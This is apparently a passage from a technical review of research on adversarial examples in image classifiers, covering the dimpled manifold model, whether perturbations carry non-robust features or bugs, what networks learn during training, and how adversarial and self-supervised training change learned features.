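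Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, corrections from misclassified examples quickly pull the decision boundary towards the image manifold. In the dimpling phase, training slowly forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each example on the correct side. An attacker fools the network by moving a picture a tiny distance ε perpendicular to the manifold to reach the boundary, then another ε to get well past it. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from the manifold rather than towards pictures of the other class.

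Both phases are easy to see when a small network learns to classify points on a line or a plane. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the two-phase model predicts. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold of real images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and rebuilds it. They then split each perturbation into parts along the manifold and at right angles to it.

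| Dataset | Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its part along the manifold | The same ratio for a random vector | Share of the effect due to the part along the manifold | Length of an attack confined to the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 8% | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% | 5.70 |

The last two columns follow almost entirely from the ratio in the first, R. If the network is nearly linear over such short distances, as Shamir and colleagues assume, the part of the perturbation along the manifold should cause 1/R² of the effect, which is 7%, 3% and 3% for the three datasets. An attack confined to the manifold should need to be R times as long. The measurements are close to both predictions, so the evidence that networks are especially sensitive off the manifold depends on R alone, and R is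 not far from its value for a random vector. On MNIST, the perturbations even lie closer to the manifold than random vectors do. The gradient seems to be spread over all directions, most of which leave the manifold simply because the manifold has few dimensions.

A direction that leaves the autoencoder's manifold can also be informative. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the length of a typical attack. An autoencoder that loses this much detail could easily discard a faint texture that predicts the label, and that texture would then count as off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues link the off-manifold dimensions to non-robust features and call the two views complementary.

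### A geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment

The dimpled manifold model offers its own explanation of how a network can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels. The first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and dogs up by 2ε, and the experimenter swaps their labels. If the second network's boundary also stays close to the images, it passes ε below those labelled "cat" (really dogs) and ε above those labelled "dog" (really cats). It would then lie ε above the dogs' original position and ε below the cats' original position, so it would match the first network's boundary and classify unaltered images correctly.

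This model does not explain why training would choose the dimpled boundary when a simpler one fits the second training set better. After the attack, every image labelled "cat" is 2ε above the original sheet and every image labelled "dog" is 2ε below it. A flat boundary along the sheet separates them without any dimples, and its margin is twice as large. Unaltered test images would lie exactly on this flat boundary, so the second network would learn nothing useful about them. Shamir and colleagues name transfer between networks as the main problem they have not solved.

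### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, together with their replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that one can deliberately construct adversarial examples without useful features. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten others, fᵢ, trained on the same data from different random starts. For an image with correct label y, it minimises

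L(f, x, target) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

so the perturbation has to fool f while the other networks still give the correct answer. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 under the fixed rule, with every label shifted by one class. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius was 2.5.

| Perturbations | Fool a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on them, true labels | Accuracy after training on them, shifted labels |
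|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled f at least 98.6% of the time but almost never fooled another network. A network trained on images with these perturbations did not learn from the perturbations. It learned to assign the shifted labels to the visible objects, so its accuracy on the true labels was well below the 10% that guessing would give.

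The second term in the formula pushes each image towards its original class, so the perturbation might contain brittle features of that class, which would mislead the new network instead of teaching it nothing. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test with random target labels, which have no systematic relation to features of the original class. Their network reached 11.3% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, so these perturbations do seem to carry almost no information about the target class.

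Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, but replied that fixing a network's bugs will not make it robust if it also relies on useful features that an attacker can reverse.

They were less convincing when they argued that networks trained under the fixed rule mostly follow the brittle features, which would be unlikely if PGD added only faint traces of them. In Nakkiran's replication, the standard ℓ2 attack supported this claim, with 33.2% accuracy on the true labels, which the brittle features predict, and 27.3% on the shifted ones. The ℓ∞ attack gave the opposite result, with 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so which features networks prefer evidently depends on the attack.

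Nakkiran also gave an example in which brittleness comes entirely from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. After one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, it was still robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the example but noted that without label noise or overfitting the network stays robust, so the brittleness also depends on the data.

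Nakkiran also raised a problem with the definition of a feature, objecting that for every robust feature there is a non-robust function with the same values on all real data, so every dataset contains "non-robust features". In the sparse coding model, for example, the linear and thresholded rules give the same answers on clean inputs, but only the thresholded rule is robust. A brittle function can therefore be informative because it agrees with a robust one on real data, while its brittleness is an artefact of its values at nearby inputs, which don't affect how well it predicts the label on real data.

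### Leakage from robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested how much a model could learn from the relabelled images using only robust features. Goh trained a linear model to predict the new labels from only the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. These features provably withstand ℓ2 changes of 0.25.

With random targets, the linear model reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set. Goh compares this with 88%, but that seems to be Ilyas and colleagues' figure for Restricted ImageNet, and their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so robust features account for roughly a quarter of the network's advantage over chance (13.5 of 53.3 points). This is a lower bound, because a deep network could use more complicated robust features. With the fixed rule, the linear model reached only 6.81%, so Goh found no leakage there and concluded that non-robust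 features plausibly explain most of the accuracy.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations are needed. A network trained only on unaltered images with wrong labels also did well on the original test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one network to the other in this way, but said this was their own hypothesis. The second network could not do well on real images if the first had used meaningless features.

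### Why mislabelled perturbed images can teach the right labels

The formulas for a two-layer network help to explain how this information gets into a perturbation. The gradient with respect to the input is the sum of aᵣ·wᵣ over the active neurons. Training adds to each wᵣ a positive multiple of aᵣ·yᵢ·xᵢ for every example i that activates the neuron. In the product, aᵣ appears squared, so its sign no longer matters:

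∇ₓf = a random part from the start of training + the sum over examples i of Cᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ, where no Cᵢ is negative.

An attack towards label +1 follows this gradient, so it adds a little of the training images labelled +1 and subtracts a little of those labelled −1. The perturbation therefore carries information about the training images and their correct labels, though at low amplitude.

Early in training, a second network trained on perturbed images xᵢ + δᵢ with new labels tᵢ accumulates the sum of tᵢ·(xᵢ + δᵢ). Suppose there are 50,000 images of length 14, the new labels are randomly +1 or −1, and every perturbation has length 0.5 and lies along the same line, pointing one way for +1 and the opposite way for −1. The original images mostly cancel because their signs are random, so their sum has length about 14 × √50,000 ≈ 3,100. Multiplying each perturbation by its label makes them all point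 the same way, so their sum has length 0.5 × 50,000 = 25,000. The second network therefore learns mainly from the perturbations, although each is much smaller than its image.

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn from adversarial perturbations when the training inputs are orthogonal to each other. Even perturbations of a few pixels carry enough information. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), they removed the restriction on the inputs for wide networks and two classes with random new labels. The network trained on the perturbed images and new labels then makes the same predictions as one trained on the original images and correct labels.

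The theory supports part of the data view, in that the perturbations carry information the first network learned from correctly labelled images. But the sum of Cᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ contains whole images, including faint copies of ears and tails, so the second network could learn from these without any separate non-robust features. The later theorem holds for any data distribution, including those whose only useful features are robust. Success with random targets is therefore only weak evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features, as Goh's experiment also suggests.

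With two classes, the fixed rule by contrast gives every image the opposite label, so the original images no longer cancel. If μ is the average of yᵢ·xᵢ and the perturbations lie along μ, the original images contribute −50,000·μ and the perturbations contribute a vector of length 25,000 in the opposite direction. The second network learns the correct rule only if μ is shorter than 0.5, in which case a perturbation of length 0.5 can reverse the average difference between the classes. In this simple linear case, learning succeeds under the fixed rule only when the feature is non-robust, so the fixed-rule experiment is still the best evidence for the data view.

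### Using other networks to tell the two kinds apart

Crawford and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an adversarial example uses features of the data. They train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random start, and average their predictions. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of class probabilities, to measure how far the attack changes this average. They then divide the result by the typical distance between clean images of the original class and the target class.

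A score near 1 means that, for the other networks, the image has changed as much as if it had been replaced by a real image of the target class. A score near 0 means that the attack has hardly affected the other networks, and Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs. The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10, the loosest of their three cut-offs.

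| Radius | Standard network, robust accuracy | Standard network, share of bugs | Adversarially trained network, robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network, share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

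In both networks, bugs are common among weak attacks and rare among strong ones. The pattern is the same on SVHN, where the share of attacks on the standard network that are bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. These shares depend on the cut-off. Counting only scores below 0.01 lowers the share for the standard CIFAR-10 network at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%.

Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made one set of perturbations with PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, as they had done during training. The PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

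Around a bug, the loss also rises steeply in random directions. This suggested testing sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low after a small worst-case change to them. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter features of the data stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method seems to remove many bugs without making the learned features more robust.

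The score measures transfer between networks of one architecture, which is imperfect evidence of a predictive feature. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, networks that packed correlated classes in the same way shared nearly all their weaknesses, and interference was enough to explain why. A perturbation that exploited this interference would get a high score. Conversely, a real pattern that only one network had learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of perturbation to form a continuous range, and they warn that the method may fail where training runs differ greatly in performance.

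### What share of adversarial examples are bugs

Researchers on both sides now accept that some adversarial examples use features of the data and others, called bugs, do not. They still disagree about how common each kind is, but the proportions mean little unless the attack is specified. At a radius of 8/255, only 0.2% of Crawford and colleagues' PGD examples against a standard network were bugs. At the same radius, Nakkiran searched for perturbations that other networks would ignore and succeeded 98.6% of the time. The architectures differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Almost every image seems to have both kinds of adversarial example nearby, and PGD usually finds the kind that uses features of the data.

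Crawford and colleagues suggest that PGD favours these features because they shaped the loss during training, so the gradient tends to point towards them. For someone defending a network, it is more useful to know how much vulnerability would remain without the bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation gives a rough idea. At 3/255 it reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%, but robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

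## What real networks learn first and what adversarial training changes

Theories of feature learning differ on when a network becomes brittle. In Li and Li's patch model, the weak feature outgrows the strong one from the start, so the network should be easy to fool as soon as it is accurate. In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse coding model, each neuron first specialises in a robust feature and then picks up a faint mixture of the others, so there could be an early stage when the network is fairly accurate but still hard to fool. The theories also differ on what adversarial training does to a network's features.

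The sparse coding prediction is weaker than it sounds. In the simplified calculation for that model, once a neuron has specialised, its main feature and its mixture grow in a fixed ratio, and that ratio largely determines how fragile the network is. A robust stage could therefore only come early, while neurons are still specialising.

### Features of a fixed kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found a way to write down a network's features exactly, but only in the kernel regime, where training does not change them. For n training images, the neural tangent kernel gives an n × n table of similarities, Θ, with eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ and eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. The fully trained network is then a sum of n functions:

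f(x) = the sum over i of λᵢ⁻¹ · Θ(x, X)·vᵢ·vᵢᵀ·Y.

Here X is the set of training images, Y is their labels, and Θ(x, X) is the similarities between x and each training image. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each function in the sum as a feature. After training for a time t with learning rate η, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of the component of the labels along vᵢ. When ηt = 3, that fraction is 95% for an eigenvalue of 1 and 3% for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

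They scored each feature as if it were a classifier, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes. A feature's usefulness is its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness is its accuracy after a fast gradient sign attack on that feature alone. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. One seemed to capture the dominant colour of a picture and another its horizontal edges, and they looked fairly similar across seven architectures. The kernels also had many useful features that the attack could reverse, and these looked like noise.

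Training fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first, so a network of this kind learns robust features before most non-robust ones. The order is the same in the sparse coding model, but the reason is different, because in the kernel regime no neuron can specialise and no patch signal can outgrow another. The robustness test is lenient, since the attack takes a single step and a feature counts as robust if its accuracy stays clearly above zero.

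### Attacks on partly trained networks

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, took a more direct approach and repeatedly attacked an ordinary ResNet-34 while it trained on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with ℓ∞ radii of up to 8/255 every four epochs, and more often at the beginning, and measured how often the attack succeeded. They excluded images the network already misclassified, so that low accuracy early in training would not be mistaken for brittleness.

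The success rate rose slightly while clean accuracy climbed from 60% to 80%, then stayed roughly level. Wang and Horne concluded that the network uses both kinds of feature from the start and relies somewhat more on non-robust ones as its accuracy improves. The early vulnerability fits the patch model, and the slight rise fits the sparse coding model. But the measure is ambiguous, because a partly trained network has low confidence on many images, and a small change can then flip its answer whichever features it uses.

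In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) used the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to measure how much networks rely on non-robust features. They repeated it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations from several source networks, and took the new network's accuracy on real test images as a sign of each source's reliance on these features. The new network was most accurate when the source had been trained without weight decay, although that source's own clean accuracy was only 91.8%, compared with 94.3% for a source trained with standard weight decay. A network's reliance on non-robust features therefore seems to depend on its training settings, not only on its accuracy.

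They related this to the thickness of the decision boundary. Thickness is the distance, along the line from an image to its adversarial example, over which the gap between the two classes' probabilities is between 0 and 0.75. Source networks with thinner boundaries produced more informative perturbations. Boundaries also became thinner when the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150, which suggests that networks rely more on non-robust features late in training.

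However, thickness also depends on confidence. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, it equals (ln 7)/‖w‖. Doubling all the weights and the bias halves the thickness without changing any predicted label. Some of the late thinning may therefore come from growing confidence rather than new features.

The order may also differ between layers. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's responses to clean images with its responses to the same images under noise, blur and other natural corruptions. In the shallow layers, the two responses were most alike early in training and then drifted apart, while the deeper layers showed no steady trend.

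They then tested whether keeping the early state helps. Freezing the shallow layers of a ResNet-50 early in ImageNet training raised its accuracy on corrupted photographs from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state and then training them slowly raised it to 43.1%. This is good evidence that later training removes something useful from the shallow layers. But features that are robust to blur aren't necessarily robust to attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations.

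### A preference for simple features

Many of the networks described so far are brittle because they add up many small effects, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied networks that are brittle because they rely on only one feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. They measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone.

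One of their synthetic datasets has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. In the simplest coordinate, positive examples lie above 0.1 and negative ones below −0.1, so one cut separates them. In each of the others, the two classes alternate over five slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced the values of some coordinates with those from randomly chosen examples, which breaks those coordinates' link with the label.

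Scrambling the simplest coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. On images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a lorry, the networks likewise used the digit and not the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

A classifier that averaged its evidence over all d coordinates would withstand perturbations of length up to order √d, because an attacker would have to change many coordinates. The trained networks failed under much shorter perturbations. A single perturbation fooled them on most inputs, and 99.6% of it was in the simplest coordinate.

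The preference can also lower accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made the simplest coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited the accuracy possible from that coordinate alone to 95%, the networks still relied only on it and scored about 95%. They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. After a fixed number of training steps, its weights on a one-cut coordinate are larger than those on a three-slab coordinate by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

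Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial datasets because the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They offer a definition for networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a related proof for a task in which the true label depends on whether two signs agree, so no linear rule can produce it.

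Simplicity bias alone does not determine whether robust or non-robust features come first, because a simple feature need not be brittle. In the patch model, the strong and weak features are equally simple. In the sparse coding model, simplicity favours the brittle rule, because the linear rule along Mw* needs only one cut, while the robust rule needs a threshold for every feature.

*Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* raises a similar difficulty by reporting that networks first classify inputs by simple statistics, such as the mean and covariance, and use more complicated ones only later. In the sparse coding model, the difference between the class means lies along Mw*, so a network that started with the means would learn the brittle direction first. Allen-Zhu and Li's network doesn't, because its scheduled threshold makes the neurons specialise.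 If real networks have no equivalent of that threshold, they could easily learn the brittle direction first.

### How comparable the measurements are

Learning a feature means something different in each of these studies, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Tsilivis and Kempe split a fixed kernel into functions, Shah and colleagues chose the features in advance, and Wang and Horne counted successful attacks without identifying any features. For example, a network might first learn to use the dominant colour of a picture. Colour may count as both simple and robust, yet the network could still be easy to attack at that stage if many pictures had colours close to the boundary between classes.

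The evidence counts against the patch model in its pure form, where the strong feature hardly grows under standard training. Li and Li's own standard network learned a good deal from robust features on CIFAR-10. There is less evidence for a distinct robust stage. A better test would score a network at many points during standard training on two sets of images, one rebuilt from robust features and one from non-robust features. Li and Li's theory predicts that the non-robust score rises first, and the sparse coding theory predicts the opposite. None of the three studies made this comparison.

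### Three descriptions of adversarial training

According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training changes each neuron slightly, removing the faint mixture and leaving the main feature in place. According to Li and Li, it makes the network base its answers on strong features instead of weak ones. According to Elimadi's work on superposition, it makes the network drop features, mostly non-robust ones.

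Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust features of a standard kernel, but could not get a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. This suggests that adversarial training has to change features as well as drop the non-robust ones. The result is less conclusive because the test of robustness was lenient. Features that each resist a single-step attack can still fail when an attacker changes all of them at once.

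### Brittle parts of robust features

Cleaning and replacement also imply different relations between brittle and robust features. A network can replace brittle features with robust ones if the two are separate patterns. But if the brittle features are parts of the robust ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of a dog, removing one affects the other.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tested whether brittle and robust features are entangled. It trained networks on perturbed and relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, then tested them on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, networks that had learned only brittle features should do no better than chance on the rebuilt images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The radius is the ℓ2 radius used to train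 the network that supplied the features.

| Training of the tested network | Original test images | Rebuilt, standard network | Rebuilt, radius 1/16 | Rebuilt, radius 1/2 | Rebuilt, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial, radius 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
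| Perturbed images, fixed-rule targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The network trained with random targets scored well above chance on the images rebuilt from robust features, but the kind of leakage Goh measured could explain much of this. The fixed-rule network, which leakage should not help, beat chance by only 1 to 4 points. Crawford and colleagues found that rebuilt images also seem to keep some non-robust features, which could explain a gap of that size without any entanglement.

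On ImageNet-9, a set of larger photographs, the fixed-rule network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, compared with 11.1% for guessing evenly among the nine classes. This evidence looks stronger, but a tendency to answer "dog" could raise the score if ImageNet-9 has as many dogs as Restricted ImageNet, which has the same classes. These experiments support entanglement only moderately, though it is plausible and would fit the sparse coding model, whose brittle direction consists of tiny amounts of the robust features.

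The first two rows of the table show more about what adversarial training changes. The standard network scored 69.2% on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network's features, so it could use most of them. The adversarially trained network scored only 9.9% on images rebuilt from the standard network's features, which it could not use. This agrees with Li and Li's measurements on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training mainly suppressed non-robust features. Many of the remaining robust features seem to be ones that standard training also learns. On ImageNet-9, however, the adversarially trained network scored 44.1% on images rebuilt from a standard network, so the suppression there was far from complete.

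### Why slightly robust networks give more transferable attacks

Entanglement could also explain why attacks made on robust networks transfer so well to other networks. A dog has many small details that each predict "dog". One standard network may rely on the texture of the nose and another on the fur around the ears. An attack on one network only has to alter the details that network uses, so it may not fool the other. A slightly robust network is harder to fool through small details, so the attacker has to alter a larger pattern, which many networks recognise in some form.

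The experiments used CIFAR-10 perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 2 and tested them on standard networks of several architectures. Perturbations aimed at a chosen wrong label hardly ever transferred from a standard ResNet-50, but transferred far more often from one trained adversarially at a radius of about 1/16. The improvement was slight when any wrong label counted as a success. Transfer weakened again at larger training radii.

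Standard networks followed a similar pattern on the rebuilt images and were most accurate at a radius of 1/32. The proposed reason is that training at a larger radius makes a network ignore some features that standard networks still use, including features that would survive a smaller perturbation. So adversarial training may mainly clean features at a small radius but drop many of them at a large one.

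### Comparisons of network internals

Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the tangent kernel of an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, whose features were free to change. They measured how far the kernel had rotated from its starting point, its overall size, and how much of it the 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for. The kernel rotated further under adversarial training than under standard training, but it nearly stopped after a few epochs. It also stayed orders of magnitude smaller than under standard training, and the largest eigenvalues accounted for more of it.

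The early turn fits the idea that adversarial training produces different features, and the concentration on a few eigenvalues fits the idea that it relies on fewer features. The comparison provides little evidence on whether adversarial training purifies existing features, because both networks started from random weights and had no features from clean training to purify.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, started from GPT-2 Small, a trained language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained one copy further on ordinary text and another on the same text with adversarial perturbations of the word representations. Both copies scored above 99% on a test of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. Elimadi used a sparse autoencoder to count the features active on the test's prompts, and found 1,612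 in the standard copy and 1,196 in the adversarially trained one, or 26% fewer.

Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces a given share of the behaviour. To reach 70%, the standard copy needed 512 connections and the robust copy needed 1,000. At 85%, both needed 1,000. To reach 95%, the standard copy needed 16,000 and the robust copy needed 2,000. The last part of the standard copy's behaviour seems to depend on thousands of small contributions, and adversarial training seems to remove most of that dependence. This resembles the removal of a dense mixture, although the experiment did not test whether these small contributions made the standard copy vulnerable.

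Adversarial training can also make a network use more features. On the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, adversarially trained networks combined several simple features, which made them somewhat more robust, but they still ignored all the complex ones. Bereska and colleagues attribute their mixed results to differences in spare capacity, arguing that networks add features when the task is easy for their size and drop them otherwise.

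### Whether all three descriptions could be right

The descriptions partly differ in what they count. In the sparse coding model, the same change can be described in two ways. If we compare neurons before and after adversarial training, training has cleaned them. But the mixtures all lie along Mw*, which is itself a useful non-robust feature, so if we list the directions that the network responds to, training has dropped one.

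To distinguish these accounts, one could take a trained network, adversarially train all its layers, and match the features before and after. If adversarial training cleans features, most should keep nearly the same direction and lose faint components that they share. If it replaces them, strong new directions should appear with no counterpart in the original network. If it drops features, some of the old directions should shrink to almost nothing while the rest stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li came closest to this test when they compared neurons before and after adversarial training, but they had fixed the earlier layers of their ResNet-34 at robust weights.

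Different changes could also dominate in different layers. Bereska and colleagues found opposite trends in the early and deep layers of a ResNet-18, which would fit early layers dropping faint patterns while deeper layers build more features from what remains. The dominant change may also depend on the stage of training. In the kernel measurements, features changed direction mostly in the first few epochs of adversarial training, so the network could replace features early and then make smaller adjustments over a long period.

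## Whether the results hold for pretraining without labels

In most of the theories so far, labels help create the brittleness. The correct label pushes every neuron of the sparse coding network towards the same brittle direction, and the neurons in the averaging theorems combine clusters because those clusters share a label. Many image networks now learn most of their features without labels before learning a task. If fitting labels were the main cause of brittle features, these networks should have fewer brittle features.

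There are three common ways to train on unlabelled images, known together as self-supervised learning:

- Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to represent the two copies similarly and different images differently.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image, and the network learns to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images.

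Researchers usually test what such a network, called an encoder, has learned by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its outputs for labelled images. This is called linear probing.

### Non-robust features under four objectives

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a group based mainly at Peking University tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They used the features of supervised classifiers to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, following the method of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on each version under four objectives, fitted a linear classifier on top of each network using the same version, and tested it on ordinary images.

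The table gives relative usefulness, which is the accuracy after training on rebuilt images divided by the accuracy after training on the originals.

| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
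| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

The non-robust CIFAR-10 images worked very well for supervised learning but lost between 49% and 69% of their usefulness under the other objectives. On Tiny ImageNet the loss was at least 85%. The group concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training objective. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone adds to the training images of one class and that a classifier learns to rely on. They think a truly useful feature must work under every objective, so they judge a feature by its worst score.

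This is a much stricter standard than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. Colour helps to recognise a frog, but it would do badly by the stricter standard because contrastive training usually recolours images at random, which discourages the network from using colour. The backdoor comparison also has a weakness, because a backdoor pattern does not occur in ordinary images, whereas supervised networks trained on the non-robust images did well on ordinary test images. Engstrom and colleagues never claimed that every model would learn such features, so the results show limits on how widely networks use them but do not rule out that they are in the data.

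The features were still somewhat useful to the other objectives. If a contrastive encoder scores 80% after training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a relative usefulness of 0.433 means it would score about 35% after training on the non-robust ones, which is well above chance.

### What a fair control would be

A supervised classifier supplied the features for these images, which may have favoured supervised learners. As a control, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also builds non-robust CIFAR-10 images from self-supervised models in an appendix. The table gives accuracy for images built up from random noise.

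| Model that supplied the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of features worked best for the objective that had produced it, although the masked model's features helped contrastive learning almost as much. When the group started from photographs instead of noise, the contrastive model's features gave 41.8% under contrastive learning and 22.2% under supervised learning. The control supports the idea that networks trained for the same objective share brittle features that networks trained for other objectives use less.

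However, it leaves two other problems. The first is that the objectives used different architectures. Masked modelling used a small vision transformer and diffusion used a U-Net, while supervised and contrastive learning used ResNets. Perturbations made on ResNets often transfer poorly to transformers regardless of the training objective, so the comparison between supervised and contrastive learning is the cleanest.

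The other problem is that a self-supervised encoder is trained without the labels. A non-robust image looks mostly like the photograph it was built from, and only a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 or less matches its new label. Supervised training can adjust every layer to detect this change. A self-supervised encoder learns to represent the visible picture, and the linear classifier has to use whatever trace of the change is left. The robust images had no such limit on the size of the change, so they could show the labelled class clearly. An encoder could therefore easily do badly on the non-robust images even if they contained real patterns.

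A fairer test would pretrain encoders of one architecture on ordinary images with each objective, then train only the linear classifiers on the non-robust images. This test, which the group did not run, would measure whether each encoder already represents the brittle patterns.

### Robust images are not enough

The group also questioned whether training on robust features alone makes a network robust. In the conference version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a supervised network trained on robust images kept 15.7% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 but only 3.7% under AutoAttack, and the group called the apparent robustness false. A later version of the paper raised the AutoAttack figure to 18.9%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The result depends strongly on data augmentation, since robust accuracy was 8.2% without it and 19.5% with random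 flips and crops. The two groups now nearly agree that training on robust images gives a supervised network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training does.

Self-supervised encoders gained almost no robustness from training on the robust images. All three encoders had less than 3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, whether the images came from a supervised or a contrastive model. The group concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

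That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The robust images still contain brittle details from their random starting images. Supervised training does little to make a network learn these details, because they are unrelated to the label. A contrastive network is trained to tell individual images apart, so it can use any detail that helps.

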